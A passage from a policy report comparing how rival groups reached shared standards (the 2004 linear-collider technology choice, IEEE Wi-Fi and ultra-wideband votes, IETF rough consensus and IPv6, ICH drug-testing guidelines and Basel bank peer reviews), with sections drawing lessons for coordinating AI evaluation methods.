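The losers would also have gained little by breaking the promise. DESY's chairman, Albrecht Wagner, said that without worldwide endorsement of one technology, building the collider would be "unthinkable". In July, Barish briefed FALC, a group of national funding agencies, on the panel's procedure without saying which way it was leaning (FALC 2004). In September the agencies praised the clear choice and said they looked forward to helping focus research on it, according to FALC's *Meeting of Funding Agencies to discuss the status and funding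 prospects* (2004). A laboratory that stuck to copper would have had to ask these agencies to support a collider that nobody else planned to build. This matches the case in the connector game where both sides get roughly nothing from a mismatch, so neither has a reason to break the agreement.

The panel had also kept the winner's extra reward small. DESY gained prestige and a head start, but the collider did not adopt its detailed TESLA design or its Hamburg site. SLAC and KEK still had much to contribute. Whichever cavities the new machine used, it needed other parts, such as a positron source and a system for the final focusing of the beams. Those other parts had caused the main troubles at the first linear collider, which SLAC ran from 1988 to 1998.

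The rival collaborations agreed to give way to a single one. In November 2004, 220 people met at KEK, a laboratory on the losing side, and split into six working groups on subjects such as the main accelerator, the injectors and delivering the beams to the collision point. From 2005 the groups handed their work over to the Global Design Effort, a new organisation under Barish. It delivered the collider's full technical design to ICFA in June 2013, according to the project's newsletter, NewsLine.

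### Two detectors become one

Rival groups also combined their designs for the detectors, the large instruments that would record the collisions. A group based mainly in Asia had proposed one called GLD, and a group based mainly in Europe had proposed one called LDC. Around 2007 the two groups merged their concepts into the International Large Detector, so no panel had to choose between them. The concepts were similar enough to allow a compromise, which was not possible between niobium and copper. GLD had a magnetic field of 3 tesla and LDC one of 4, and the merged design used 3.5.

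A separate detector concept called SiD remained after the merger, and NewsLine (2010) mentions two validated detector groups. The collider's plan allowed two detectors to take turns at the collision point, so the groups could stop merging without making the hardest choice, which was between the last two designs.

The project has kept using expert panels when it has to choose between designs. *ILC-CC Design Down-Select Review* (2023) sets out the task of a panel on crab cavities, which tilt the bunches of particles so that they overlap fully when they meet. The reviewers had to assess the proposed designs against one functional specification, identify their risks and examine the plans for prototypes.

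### A design without a host

No government has agreed to host the collider or pay for it. The panel's charge assumed that construction would begin before 2010, and in 2004 Calder and Jackson gave the startup year as 2015, with a question mark. ICFA knew it lacked government commitments. Two days before the Beijing announcement, IUPAP (2004), the physics union that created ICFA, recorded in its meeting minutes that governments were showing more interest but that hosting, financing and managing such a machine remained problems.

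Japan has been the leading candidate to host the collider since 2012. ICFA's *Preparation for the ILC Pre-Lab* (2020) established an international team to prepare for construction there. The team later formed a panel to study how governments might decide on a global project of this kind (ILC International Development Team, *International Expert Panel*). The panel could suggest a process but, like the 2004 panel, it could not make a government spend money.

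By July 2024 even the old technical choice was partly open again. *LC Vision* (List, 2024) considers building a linear collider either in Japan or at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. In Japan the machine would use the cold technology, but at CERN the initial technology was undecided. The 2004 agreement had lasted two decades among the people designing the collider, but CERN, as a possible new host, had its own preferences and had spent many years on a copper design called CLIC.

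Europe's latest strategy has not brought construction of the linear collider closer. In December 2025 the European Strategy Group recommended a circular collider as CERN's next large machine and support for research on several accelerating technologies. It also kept the upgraded Large Hadron Collider, CERN's existing machine, as the highest priority. According to NewsLine's *First reflections on the recommendations of the European Strategy Group* (2025), working out the consequences for the linear collider was expected to take time.

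The laboratories and the governments had different incentives. Accepting the cold technology meant that SLAC and KEK had to change their research programmes, but it kept them in the project. Hosting the collider would cost a government billions, and physicists everywhere would use the results, so each government has a reason to wait for another to volunteer. ICFA's procedure could settle the choice of technology because the losing laboratories preferred the rival's technology to no collider at all, but it did not change the governments' incentive to wait.

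### What a panel on AI tests would need

A panel of this kind could compare rival methods of testing AI models, such as two protocols for measuring how much a model knows about virology. It would first need an equivalent of Loew's reviews. For this, testers would run both protocols on the same models with agreed definitions, reasoning effort and numbers of attempts. SecureBio did something similar on a small scale when it gave o1 and o3 the same harder virology test. Public institutes could do it more widely if developers gave them access.

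The panel would also need to examine how each company brings out its models' abilities. DESY's people could sit in on SLAC's presentations and point out weaknesses because the laboratories were not selling competing products. But AI developers have commercial secrets to protect, and some test questions would be dangerous to publish. A panel could inspect such material in confidence, but would then lose some of the criticism from rivals that made the 2004 visits useful.

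Finding panellists would be hard too. Many people who understand frontier testing work for the developers or depend on them for contracts and access. ICFA's approach could help. The panel would draw members from competing companies and public institutes, and vote by secret ballot so that employees could disagree with their employers. Members would still have to set aside months for the work, and if they chose a particular set of questions, those might be obsolete by the time the panel reported. It would do better to choose rules for attempts, elicitation and scoring, and let testers replace the questions as models improve. This would be like choosing a collider technology rather than a design, and it would leave useful work for companies whose methods weren't chosen.

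AI developers lack the physicists' strongest reason to agree. There could be only one collider, so a laboratory that rejected the panel's choice would have been left without a machine. AI developers can sell their models without using the same tests, so their chief executives have much less reason than the directors of SLAC and KEK had to promise in advance to accept whatever a panel recommends. The companies also lack shared funders who want them to unite, although governments and large customers could partly fill that role. Even then, compliance with a panel's choice would be harder to check than it was with ICFA's, because a developer can adopt a protocol in name but put too little effort into elicitation, while a laboratory cannot pass off copper cavities as niobium ones.

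## Agreement among rival companies: supermajority votes, rough consensus and working code

Unlike the collider laboratories, which left the choice between designs to an outside panel, companies that sell competing products usually negotiate it in standards committees. Many of these committees require far more than a simple majority. At a meeting in Waikoloa, Hawaii, in January 2006, two of them ended long disputes within a few days of each other. One unanimously adopted a merged design for a faster version of Wi-Fi, and the other voted to abandon its project.

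Both groups belonged to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body whose 802 committee writes standards for local networks. The Wi-Fi group, 802.11n, wanted to carry at least 100 megabits per second. The other group, 802.15.3a, worked on ultra-wideband radio, which spreads a weak signal over a very wide range of frequencies. That group aimed for at least 110 megabits per second over about 10 metres, enough for several video streams at once.

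### One set of rules

The two groups chose between proposals in much the same way. Shoemake (2003), in *TGn Selection Procedure*, sets out the Wi-Fi group's rules and credits the ultra-wideband group with the original version. Members first drop any complete proposal that fewer than 25% of voters want to keep. They then eliminate the least popular proposal in each round of voting, and rival teams can merge proposals between rounds. The last proposal left needs 75% in a confirmation vote. If it falls short, those who voted no explain what would change their minds, the proposal's authors respond, and the group votes again. If it fails again, the group brings back the last three proposals and resumes the elimination rounds.

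A proposal can therefore win the final round with 51% and still have to persuade about half of those who voted against it. Votes belong to individuals rather than companies, but many voters work for firms with a stake in the result.

### Three Wi-Fi camps merge

In November 2004 the Wi-Fi group considered 4 complete proposals and 21 partial ones. A partial proposal could survive only by merging with a complete one. All four complete proposals met the 25% threshold, according to the group's minutes (IEEE (2004)). By January 2005 three remained. TGn Sync received 132 votes that month, WWiSE 84 and MITMOT 23, and MITMOT dropped out (IEEE (2005)). In March TGn Sync beat WWiSE by 178 votes to 153, but only 182 of 322 voters then confirmed it (IEEE (2005)).

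According to Internet News' *802.11n Standard Stalls Again*, both leading camps relied on MIMO, a technique that uses several antennas at once to send more data. TGn Sync wanted every device to support wide 40 MHz channels with at least two antennas. WWiSE wanted to require only 20 MHz channels and use more antennas, partly because Europe and Japan did not yet permit the wider channels.

TGn Sync's opponents submitted 381 comments, and its authors spent six hours answering them at the next meeting, in May. Of the 114 comments on how devices share the channel, the authors accepted 14 outright and 18 in part, and "respectfully" disagreed with 65 (Hillman, 2005, *Minutes of High Throughput Task Group .11n Session*). They also said that they had offered to merge with WWiSE, even if that meant starting from scratch, and that WWiSE had not acted on the offer. The second confirmation vote failed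 by 96 to 98. Far fewer people voted than in March, so the result partly reflects who travelled to Australia, but TGn Sync had clearly lost momentum.

Under the rules, MITMOT now came back, putting the group where it had been six months earlier. Instead of voting again, the three teams announced in July that they would write a joint proposal, and asked for time to work in private. One participant asked whether the three camps together held 75% of the votes and was told that this was likely but not guaranteed. Another pointed out that the teams had written all three original proposals in private anyway. The group agreed by 195 to 2, according to the July minutes (Hillman 2005). About 40 companies were involved, and if they failed, voting would start again (eWeek 2005).

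In October, Intel, Atheros, Broadcom and a few other companies launched their own Enhanced Wireless Consortium, according to eWeek's *Next Generation Wi-Fi Standard Gets Nod*. This could have split the industry. Greg Raleigh, head of the chip company Airgo, says in Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006) that the consortium suggested it could replace the IEEE's work. But the Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade group that certifies Wi-Fi products, made clear that it would not take part in the consortium's efforts outside the IEEE. Bill McFarland of Atheros, however, said that the official merger had made little progress until the consortium appeared.

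The consortium's design was close enough to the joint proposal for the two sides to reconcile them (RF Globalnet, *The Adoption Of An 802.11n Draft Proposal*, 2006). Days before the Hawaii meeting, the companies approved a combined version by 40 to 0 (Sutherland, *Faster Wi-Fi Proposal Passes Hurdle*, 2006). The full group then confirmed it by 184 to 0, with four abstentions. By then the merger team had met for 300 hours since July (Hillman 2006).

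The merged design settled many disputes by making features optional. Its mandatory features allowed about 150 megabits per second, and its optional ones up to about 600. Phone makers, whose devices might have room for only one antenna, could use different parts of the standard from television makers. When someone objected that manufacturers typically ignore options, the presenters replied that these options were not redundant and that some features would depend on them.

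### Two ultra-wideband camps do not

The ultra-wideband group had narrowed its field to two designs by early 2004. MB-OFDM, backed by Intel and Texas Instruments among others, divided the signal among 14 frequency bands. DS-UWB, backed mainly by the chipmaker Freescale, spread it across the whole range. Each camp had its own industry alliance, the WiMedia Alliance for MB-OFDM and the UWB Forum for DS-UWB (Tech Monitor).

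In March 2004 the group voted 62 to 54 against having a committee examine whether a compromise was possible. The next day MB-OFDM beat DS-UWB by 82 to 53, but only 85 of 135 voters confirmed it, short of the 102 it needed. Opposition from 34 voters was enough to block it, and 50 opposed it.

*Orlando Meeting Minutes* (Wineinger, 2004) reproduces the opponents' explanations of their votes. Many doubted that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, would let MB-OFDM transmit at full power, because its signal hopped between bands. Others called it too complex or complained that its supporters had no working chips. Several explanations contain almost identical paragraphs, which suggests that some opponents coordinated. Opponents often said they would change their votes only if the standard also allowed DS-UWB.

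To do this, DS-UWB's supporters proposed giving every device a slow common mode, running at 9.2 megabits per second, for coordinating with other devices. Each device would use either of the two designs for fast transfers. *Berlin Meeting Minutes* (Wineinger, 2004) records that Roberto Aiello, speaking for the MB-OFDM side, replied that companies become less willing to restart development once they have invested in chips. He also argued that the plan would fragment the market and preserve DS-UWB's work at other companies' expense. Two members presenting the view of consumer electronics firms warned that customers would not know which products worked together and would return more of them.

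The group kept switching between the designs without confirming either. The table compares some of its votes with the Wi-Fi group's, leaving out abstentions.

| Date | Group | Design put to the vote | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 802.15.3a | MB-OFDM | 85 | 50 | 63.0% |
| July 2004 | 802.15.3a | DS-UWB | 72 | 76 | 48.6% |
| September 2004 | 802.15.3a | DS-UWB | 62 | 73 | 45.9% |
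| September 2004 | 802.15.3a | MB-OFDM | 70 | 54 | 56.5% |
| March 2005 | 802.15.3a | DS-UWB | 86 | 66 | 56.6% |
| March 2005 | 802.11n | TGn Sync | 182 | 140 | 56.5% |
| May 2005 | 802.11n | TGn Sync | 96 | 98 | 49.5% |
| January 2006 | 802.11n | Joint proposal | 184 | 0 | 100% |

In March 2005 the FCC granted a waiver that let MB-OFDM devices transmit at full power. Aiello told the group that this removed the number one reason for voting against his design (Wineinger (2005), in *Atlanta Meeting Minutes*). The deadlock continued, so the regulatory objection was probably not the main obstacle. The group later voted 71 to 4 in Hawaii, with 10 abstentions, to recommend withdrawing the project (McInnis (2006), in *Waikoloa TG3a Interim Meeting Minutes*).

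Bob Heile, who chaired the parent working group, told IEEE staff in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR* (Heile, 2006) that one alliance would have accepted a joint proposal, but the other would not and had enough votes to block progress. The members had finally agreed to "duke it out in the market place". Heile did not name the alliance that refused, but he presumably meant the MB-OFDM side, since DS-UWB's supporters had repeatedly proposed the common mode. The MB-OFDM side had a reason to refuse, because the compromise would have let its competitor survive.

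Heile had also told colleagues in January that the 75% rule made blocking easy and that the IEEE did not know how to deal with economic pressure on voters. A colleague replied in *Proposed action on 802.15.3a PAR withdrawal* (Sherman, 2006) with possible remedies, including lowering the threshold to 66%, giving votes to companies instead of individuals, and splitting a project in two after a stalemate. None of the failed votes in the table would have passed at 66%, since none reached 64%. MB-OFDM would have passed in March 2004 under a simple majority rule, but the companies behind DS-UWB could still have sold their own chips.

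Secret ballots might have reduced the pressure on voters, as they may have done on the collider panel. The ultra-wideband group tried them for a time, and in March 2005 it voted 90 to 41 to keep them. But two days later, 56 members asked for a roll call on DS-UWB. A roll call needed only 25% support under the rules, so the minutes list how everyone voted.

### Why only one of them merged

Part of the difference was technical. The Wi-Fi camps disagreed mainly about channel widths, numbers of antennas and which features to require, so they could compromise by adjusting numbers and adding options. The two ultra-wideband signals were fundamentally different, and Tech Monitor judged a compromise between them nearly impossible. Similarly, the collider's detector groups could settle on a middle value, an option its cavity teams didn't have.

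Yet a shared ultra-wideband standard was technically possible. Besides the common mode, a company called Pulse~LINK offered a solution that would have supported both designs (Microwave Journal). The larger difference between the Wi-Fi and ultra-wideband cases was probably what each company could expect if talks failed. New Wi-Fi products had to work with the many already in use, and the organisation that certified them was backing the IEEE. A breakaway design would have started without that compatibility or backing. Ultra-wideband was a new market with few products to be compatible with, and each camp already had an alliance that could publish and promote its design. In terms of the connector game, a mismatch was worth close to zero to the Wi-Fi companies, while the ultra-wideband companies thought they might win the whole market.

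Money already spent also made compromise harder. DS-UWB's supporters had chips on the way to market and MB-OFDM's supporters had committed to developing their own, so whichever side gave way would have wasted product development as well as the work of writing a proposal. The Wi-Fi camps also had investments to protect, including Airgo's early MIMO chips, but their merged design kept many of the features they had invested in.

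Outside alliances had opposite effects in the two cases. The Enhanced Wireless Consortium let a few large chipmakers settle details quickly and bring the result back to the IEEE, whereas the ultra-wideband alliances gave their members an alternative to reaching agreement within the IEEE.

The first draft of the 802.11n Wi-Fi standard failed a ballot in May 2006 (Hachman, 2006, *Draft 802.11n Standard Fails to Pass*). The Wi-Fi Alliance then planned an interim standard so that companies could start work on products before the IEEE finished, according to eWeek's *802.11n Standard Makes Progress in London Meeting*. The IEEE approved the final version in September 2009, more than two years after its target date, when products based on a draft were already common.

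Ultra-wideband did much worse. Intel stopped developing the chips in 2008, and in 2009 the WiMedia Alliance announced that it would hand its specifications to other industry groups and close. Ultra-wideband later reached many smartphones, but mainly to measure distances rather than carry video. The standard's failure may not have been the main cause. Heile mentioned serious regulatory hurdles around the world, and faster Wi-Fi took over some of the same uses.

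Formal approval does not guarantee success either. In the 1990s Hewlett-Packard had enough influence to get the IEEE to set up a group for its network technology, VG-AnyLAN, despite protests from other members. Network Computing reports that the group had shut down by 1997 because no other company had built the technology.

### A hum instead of a vote

The IETF, the volunteer body that writes Internet specifications, tries to avoid counting votes. In 1992 the computer scientist David Clark summed up its approach: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." The IETF has no formal membership, so it could not easily decide who could vote. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, where the group is supposed to make its final decisions.

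*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282; Resnick, 2014) distinguishes rough consensus from full consensus. A group has full consensus when everybody can live with a choice, even if some would have preferred another. It has rough consensus when somebody still objects but the group has properly considered the objection and concluded, for good reasons, that it should not stop the work. The group's chair decides whether this has happened.

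A chair should therefore ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" rather than whether everyone likes it. Suppose some engineers prefer format A and others prefer format B. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with A, several people will object, and others will object to B. The group will then look deadlocked even if everyone could accept either format. The chair can separate serious faults from matters of taste by asking for the reasons behind each objection.

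At meetings, chairs sometimes ask supporters of each option to hum. This gives a sense of the room without suggesting that the exact number of people matters. Resnick recommends using the hum to decide where the discussion should start. If option A gets the louder hum, the chair can ask its opponents what is wrong with it. The group may then find a fatal flaw in A and turn to B. When the hums are evenly matched, a chair can toss a coin to decide which proposal to discuss first, because the group must still deal with any serious flaw in that proposal.

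This leads to two results that would be strange in an election. First, a large majority may not amount to even rough consensus. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people say a new protocol document is ready, and five object that the protocol will congest the network and has no way of slowing down when it does. Nobody answers the objection, so there is no rough consensus, because the technical problem is still there. Second, an unresolved problem still prevents consensus if the person who raised it loses interest and leaves.

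In the other example, about half a dozen experts are doing the technical work. One wants to replace a well-tested algorithm with a more elegant one that runs especially well on that expert's hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm also runs well enough on that hardware and that a new one carries more risk. The first expert then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues from the same company, to post messages in support. The chair asks each of them for new technical information and gets no reply. There can still be rough consensus to keep the existing algorithm, with five people in favor and a hundred against, because the group has already answered the only objection.

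Recruiting extra voters could decide an IEEE contest but should not affect a decision made by rough consensus. Rough consensus, however, depends heavily on the chair. Resnick says the case of five against a hundred is probably the hardest decision a chair could face and would be incredibly difficult to sort out on appeal. He also says the IETF often falls short of these principles, with chairs treating hums as votes. His document is a non-binding guide, and it departs from an older IETF description of rough consensus as the group's "dominant view".

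Anyone who thinks a chair has made a mistake can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground. Under Bradner's *The Internet Standards Process* (1996), an objector goes first to the chair, then to the director for that area of work, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board.

Resnick especially criticizes deals in which two sides stop objecting to each other's proposals and include both, because this leaves two unsolved problems instead of one. The merged Wi-Fi design is open to that criticism because it has a long list of options, although its designers had defended each one on technical grounds. A stricter process might have produced a simpler standard or driven some of the companies away.

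Rough consensus would not necessarily have saved the ultra-wideband project either. After the FCC's waiver, a chair could have ruled that the main objection to MB-OFDM no longer applied and declared rough consensus in its favour, but Freescale would still have had its own chips and alliance. Rough consensus can stop a weak objection from holding up a document, but it does not remove a company's reasons for ignoring the document afterwards.

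### Working code as evidence

The other half of Clark's slogan means that experience with real products should count for more than a design on paper. The IETF made this part of its formal process. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) allows a specification to become an Internet Standard, the top level, only if at least two independent implementations work together and are in wide use. The specification must also have no unused features that make it much more complex.

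Independence is important because a specification can be ambiguous without its writers noticing. Two products that share the same code may work together because they share the same guess about an unclear sentence. If two teams working only from the written text build products that cannot exchange data, the text has probably left something out or one of the teams has misread it. Either way, the test reveals a problem that further debate might have missed. The IETF does not usually require any implementation at the first level, Proposed Standard, and many widely used protocols have never moved beyond it, so the evidence that those protocols work comes mostly from the market.

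### Choosing the next Internet Protocol

The IETF's best-known merger of competing designs concerned the Internet Protocol (IP), which gives each connected device an address and carries data between networks. The version then in use, IPv4, had 32-bit addresses. This allowed about 4.3 billion addresses, and the Internet was growing fast enough to use them up.

The first attempt to choose a successor came in 1992, when the Internet Architecture Board proposed building on CLNP, a protocol from a rival family of network standards. Many IETF participants were furious that a small committee seemed to be deciding for them, and the board backed down. Clark gave his speech against kings and presidents at the meeting that followed.

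The IETF then put Scott Bradner and Allison Mankin in charge of the choice. Their report, *The Recommendation for the IP Next Generation Protocol* (RFC 1752, 1995), describes how they invited papers on what a new protocol would need to do, including some from industries such as cable television and mobile phones. The IETF also drew up a list of technical criteria, and a working group estimated that addresses would run out between 2005 and 2011.

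Reviewers then compared three candidates against the criteria. SIPP, a product of earlier mergers, simplified the existing protocol and extended its addresses to 64 bits. TUBA would have replaced the existing protocol with CLNP, and CATNIP was meant to provide a common format for several families of protocols. None was ready to adopt as it stood. Reviewers considered CATNIP too incomplete. Many worried that SIPP's addresses were still too short and that its plan for moving from the old protocol was weak. With TUBA, it was unclear whether the IETF would be free to change CLNP, which another standards body had created.

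Bradner and Mankin recommended a revised version of SIPP with 128-bit addresses. It drew on TUBA's work on moving to the new protocol and on letting devices configure their own addresses, and on other IETF work on routing. The steering group approved the recommendation in November 1994, and the protocol became IPv6. The revision fixed the faults that reviewers had found in SIPP, partly with ideas from its competitors, whereas the Wi-Fi merger kept rival designs as options.

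The estimate of when addresses would run out proved good, as the central pool of IPv4 addresses was empty by February 2011. The IETF had persuaded rival designers to accept one protocol, IPv6, but network operators were very slow to adopt it. A device that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so early adopters had to run both and gained little until others followed. Many operators found ways to share IPv4 addresses instead, and IPv4 is still widely used.

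### What commercial interest does to speed

The IPv6 decision came just as the Internet was becoming a large business. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) studied whether commercialization made agreement harder, using IETF documents from 1993 to 2003. The IETF took longer to produce standards over that period, but growing technical complexity or a heavier workload could also have caused the slowdown, so Simcoe had to separate their effects from those of commercial conflict.

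The study compares specifications on the path to becoming standards with those published only for information or as experiments. Companies have a lot to gain or lose from what the first kind contains. The second kind goes through a similar process but does not have the same endorsement, so companies have less reason to fight over it. If complexity and workload fully explained the slowdown, both kinds should have been affected in much the same way.

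Simcoe estimated commercial involvement partly from participants' e-mail addresses, which showed whether they came from companies or from places such as universities. Greater commercial involvement was associated with longer delays for documents that could become standards, relative to those that could not. This fits the war-of-attrition model, which predicts that rivals hold out longer when the stakes are larger. However, companies were not randomly assigned to working groups, and they may have joined those whose standards were going to be difficult anyway. Comparing the two kinds of document reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

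### Shared software for AI evaluations

AI testers have something like running code. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. A test written in Inspect has a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a scoring method. The tester can set the number of attempts and limit tokens, and the software logs each run. In the same year Singapore's AI Verify Foundation released Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. Moonshot packages test questions, prompt templates and scoring methods so that others can reuse them.

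Software of this kind can get testers to use the same methods without much negotiation. A written instruction to "allow ten attempts" doesn't specify whether to count the best result or the average, but a program has to do one or the other. Institutes also have a selfish reason to adopt a common format, because they can then run one another's tests without rewriting them. Someone who designs a new test has a similar reason to choose the format most testers already use, so this part of the problem does look like the connector game.

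If everyone runs the same program, however, they will also share its mistakes. The IETF's demand for independent implementations suggests a better check. Suppose two teams receive the same written description of a 200-question virology test. One builds it in Inspect and the other in Moonshot, and both run it once on the same model version. Chance alone would typically make their scores differ by about 5 percentage points or less. If one team gets 41% and the other 58%, the description probably omits a choice that matters, such as how to treat refusals, or one of the teams has made an error. They can compare logs to find out which, and correct the description if it was incomplete.

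But matching scores would show only that the two teams had measured the same thing. Both might have used a poor prompt or too small a token budget and missed what the model could do. In networking, a failed connection reveals many faults immediately, and the users who depend on it complain. A safety test that understates a model's abilities still produces a plausible score, and the error may be discovered only if somebody tries harder to elicit those abilities or misuses the model.

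The nearest equivalent to an interoperability test is therefore for an outside tester to rerun a developer's evaluation on the same model and try to get a higher score. If the tester succeeds with modest extra effort, others can see that the developer's result has failed. The tester needs access to the model, often with its safeguards switched off, and only the developer can grant that access if the model is closed. Equipment makers can't block testing in the same way, because anyone can buy a rival's Wi-Fi router and check whether it connects.

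## How regulators align safety tests without a treaty: medicines and banking

Drug regulators and bank supervisors have legal power over the companies they oversee. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined its safety data, whereas an AI developer can refuse to let outsiders test its model. But these agencies have no power over their counterparts abroad, and companies face extra work when two countries demand different tests for the same product. Drug regulators coordinate through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) and bank supervisors through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, neither of which was created by a treaty.

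### How ICH writes a guideline

Regulators and drug-industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded ICH in 1990, and many other countries' regulators have joined since. Its guidelines cover matters such as which animal studies a new drug needs, how to run clinical trials and how to lay out an application.

A project begins with a concept paper, which ICH (2017) describes as a short summary of the proposal. Some projects also need a business plan. If ICH accepts the proposal, it sets up a working group of experts from regulators and industry. The formal procedure then has five steps, the first two of which RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, sets out in a textbook chapter:

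1. The experts draft a technical document that meets the aims of the concept paper. They sign it once they agree.
2. ICH's Assembly, where regulators and industry both sit, confirms that there is enough scientific consensus to go on. The regulators then adopt the text as a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator publishes the draft for comment under its own procedures, and the experts revise it. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, notes that people outside the ICH regions can comment too.
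4. The regulators in the Assembly adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect at home, in the same way as its other guidelines.

Companies therefore help to write the tests they will have to pass, but only regulators can adopt them. An agency also cannot easily rewrite the agreed tests for its own use, because any substantive change after the members sign off needs the agreement of every party, according to an internal manual of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

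### A compromise on rats and dogs

The guideline on chronic toxicity testing, known as S4, merged different regional requirements. Before testing a medicine meant for long-term use widely in people, a company gives it for months to one rodent species, usually rats, and one non-rodent species, often dogs, to look for organ damage that develops slowly. Regulators agreed at ICH's first conference in 1991 to cut the rodent study from 12 months to 6.

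Regulators did not agree until 1998 on how long safety tests in non-rodents should last. European regulators accepted 6 months, while the FDA generally wanted 12, so a company that wanted to sell in both markets had to run the longer study. Regulators examined past cases in which the second half of a 12-month study had revealed something new, concluded that 9 months would generally be long enough, and adopted that length in the guideline.

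The agreement left some differences. Europe still accepted 6-month studies, although it did not want companies to run one if they had already done a longer study. When the FDA published the guideline, it added that 12 months might still be better for some drugs, such as those acting on a new biological target. But a company could now plan one study that would usually satisfy most regulators.

Cancer testing has changed more. Companies used to dose both rats and mice for two years. A 1997 ICH guideline let them replace one of these studies, usually the one in mice, with a shorter test, such as six months in genetically modified mice. ICH then considered whether the two-year rat study was also unnecessary for some drugs. From 2013 it asked companies to predict what their rat studies would find before the results came in, and regulators compared the predictions with the outcomes. *ICH reports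 “significant milestones” reached on guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2021) lists the resulting revision of the guideline among the milestones ICH announced that year. Regulators adopted the revision in 2022, and a company can now argue from other evidence that a two-year rat study would add nothing useful.

### What a regulator risks by not adopting

ICH requires its regulatory members to implement its guidelines, according to ISPE, but it has no court and cannot fine an agency that doesn't. Even a guideline that everyone has approved can therefore remain unimplemented until national authorities act, and RAPS lists several that were in this position after one Assembly meeting.

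The FDA's manual warns that long publication delays by one region hold up everyone else's work and can undermine "good will and trust". A regulator with a reputation for delay presumably finds it harder to get its way in the next working group. ICH also uses admission as an incentive, since a regulator must implement certain basic guidelines, including the one on good clinical practice, before it can become a member. Guidelines can also spread by imitation. The Egyptian Drug Authority (2026) issued a notice adopting ICH's guidelines on drug quality, which it called globally recognised.

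Companies are not always legally required to follow an ICH guideline that their regulator has adopted. In the United States, the guideline becomes FDA guidance, and a company may propose another method. Most follow the guidance anyway, because the FDA decides whether they can sell their drugs.

Regulators also have little to gain by holding out. If one agency insists on a 12-month dog study when all the others accept nine months, its own patients may wait longer for new drugs, and its companies have to pay for the extra work. This is close to the connector game, in which a mismatch hurts both sides. Banking rules are harder to align because a country can help its banks compete by giving them lighter rules.

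### Bank standards with no legal force

The Basel Committee is made up of bank supervisors and central banks from 28 jurisdictions, which together hold 90% of the world's banking assets. Under its charter, its decisions "do not have legal force" (Basel Committee, 2018). The committee decides by consensus, and its members commit to putting the standards into domestic law by an agreed date. The standards are minimum requirements, so any country can be stricter.

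The best-known standards concern capital, roughly the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses. Supervisors weight each asset by its risk and require capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. If a bank lends €100 million to companies at a risk weight of 100%, it needs €8 million of capital. The European Union multiplies the requirement for many loans to small businesses by 0.7619, so the same amount lent to them at the same risk weight needs about €6.1 million. That makes these loans cheaper to offer but leaves less capital to cover losses if the borrowers default.

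### Supervisors grade one another

Since 2012 the Basel Committee has run peer reviews of its members' rules and published the results. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the procedure, which takes about a year.

The jurisdiction first assesses itself. Experts from other members then compare its rules with the Basel standards line by line. One expert lists every possible deviation, and another removes those that make no practical difference. The team estimates how much the remaining deviations affect a sample of banks, which normally holds at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. It uses judgement where it cannot calculate an effect. It then grades each part of the rules and the rules as a whole.

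| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition between countries |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the jurisdiction has not adopted the standards |

The overall grade should normally be at most one step above the worst grade for any part, so one serious gap limits a country's overall grade even if its other results are good. Stricter rules in one area cannot make up for weaker rules in another.

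A separate team checks the draft report, and the full committee approves it by consensus. The jurisdiction under review can comment but takes no part in that decision, and members who disagree can record their views in footnotes. The committee then publishes the report with the jurisdiction's response.

The reviewed country can also correct its rules before a cut-off date, and the team grades the corrected version. This gives officials a reason to fix small problems quickly. The committee said in 2014 that many jurisdictions had amended their regulations after its findings.

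The review teams assess only the written rules, not whether banks follow them or how well supervisors do their job. A country can therefore get the top grade while its banks break the rules.

The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) lists reviews of risk-based capital rules for every current member except the United Kingdom, which belonged to the EU when the committee carried them out. The committee graded the United States "largely compliant" in its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*. In December 2025, it gave the United Kingdom the same grade for its rules on stable funding and on large exposures to single borrowers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

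### Europe's bad grade

In December 2014, Basel Committee reviewers examined 14 parts of the EU's capital rules and found eight compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. They graded the rules "materially non-compliant" overall (*Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union*, 2014). Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* pointed out that no other jurisdiction had done so badly up to then.

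The failing part concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Basel requires banks to hold capital against the risk of losing money on a derivative when the other party's finances weaken, but the EU had exempted certain contracts from this requirement. The materially non-compliant part covered banks that use their own models to estimate credit risk, and the main problems concerned lending to small businesses, larger companies and governments.

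The European Commission defended these choices in its reply, which Mondo Visione reproduces. It said that small businesses needed bank credit to support growth and employment, and that the Basel Committee had itself decided in September 2014 to make major changes to the derivatives requirement.

The EU kept its main exceptions despite the bad grade. It retained the exemption for certain derivatives and later extended the discount for small-business loans to larger ones. Public criticism may persuade a government to correct a drafting mistake, but cheaper credit for small businesses is popular, and the bad grade was the only direct penalty for keeping the discount.

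### Waiting for the Americans

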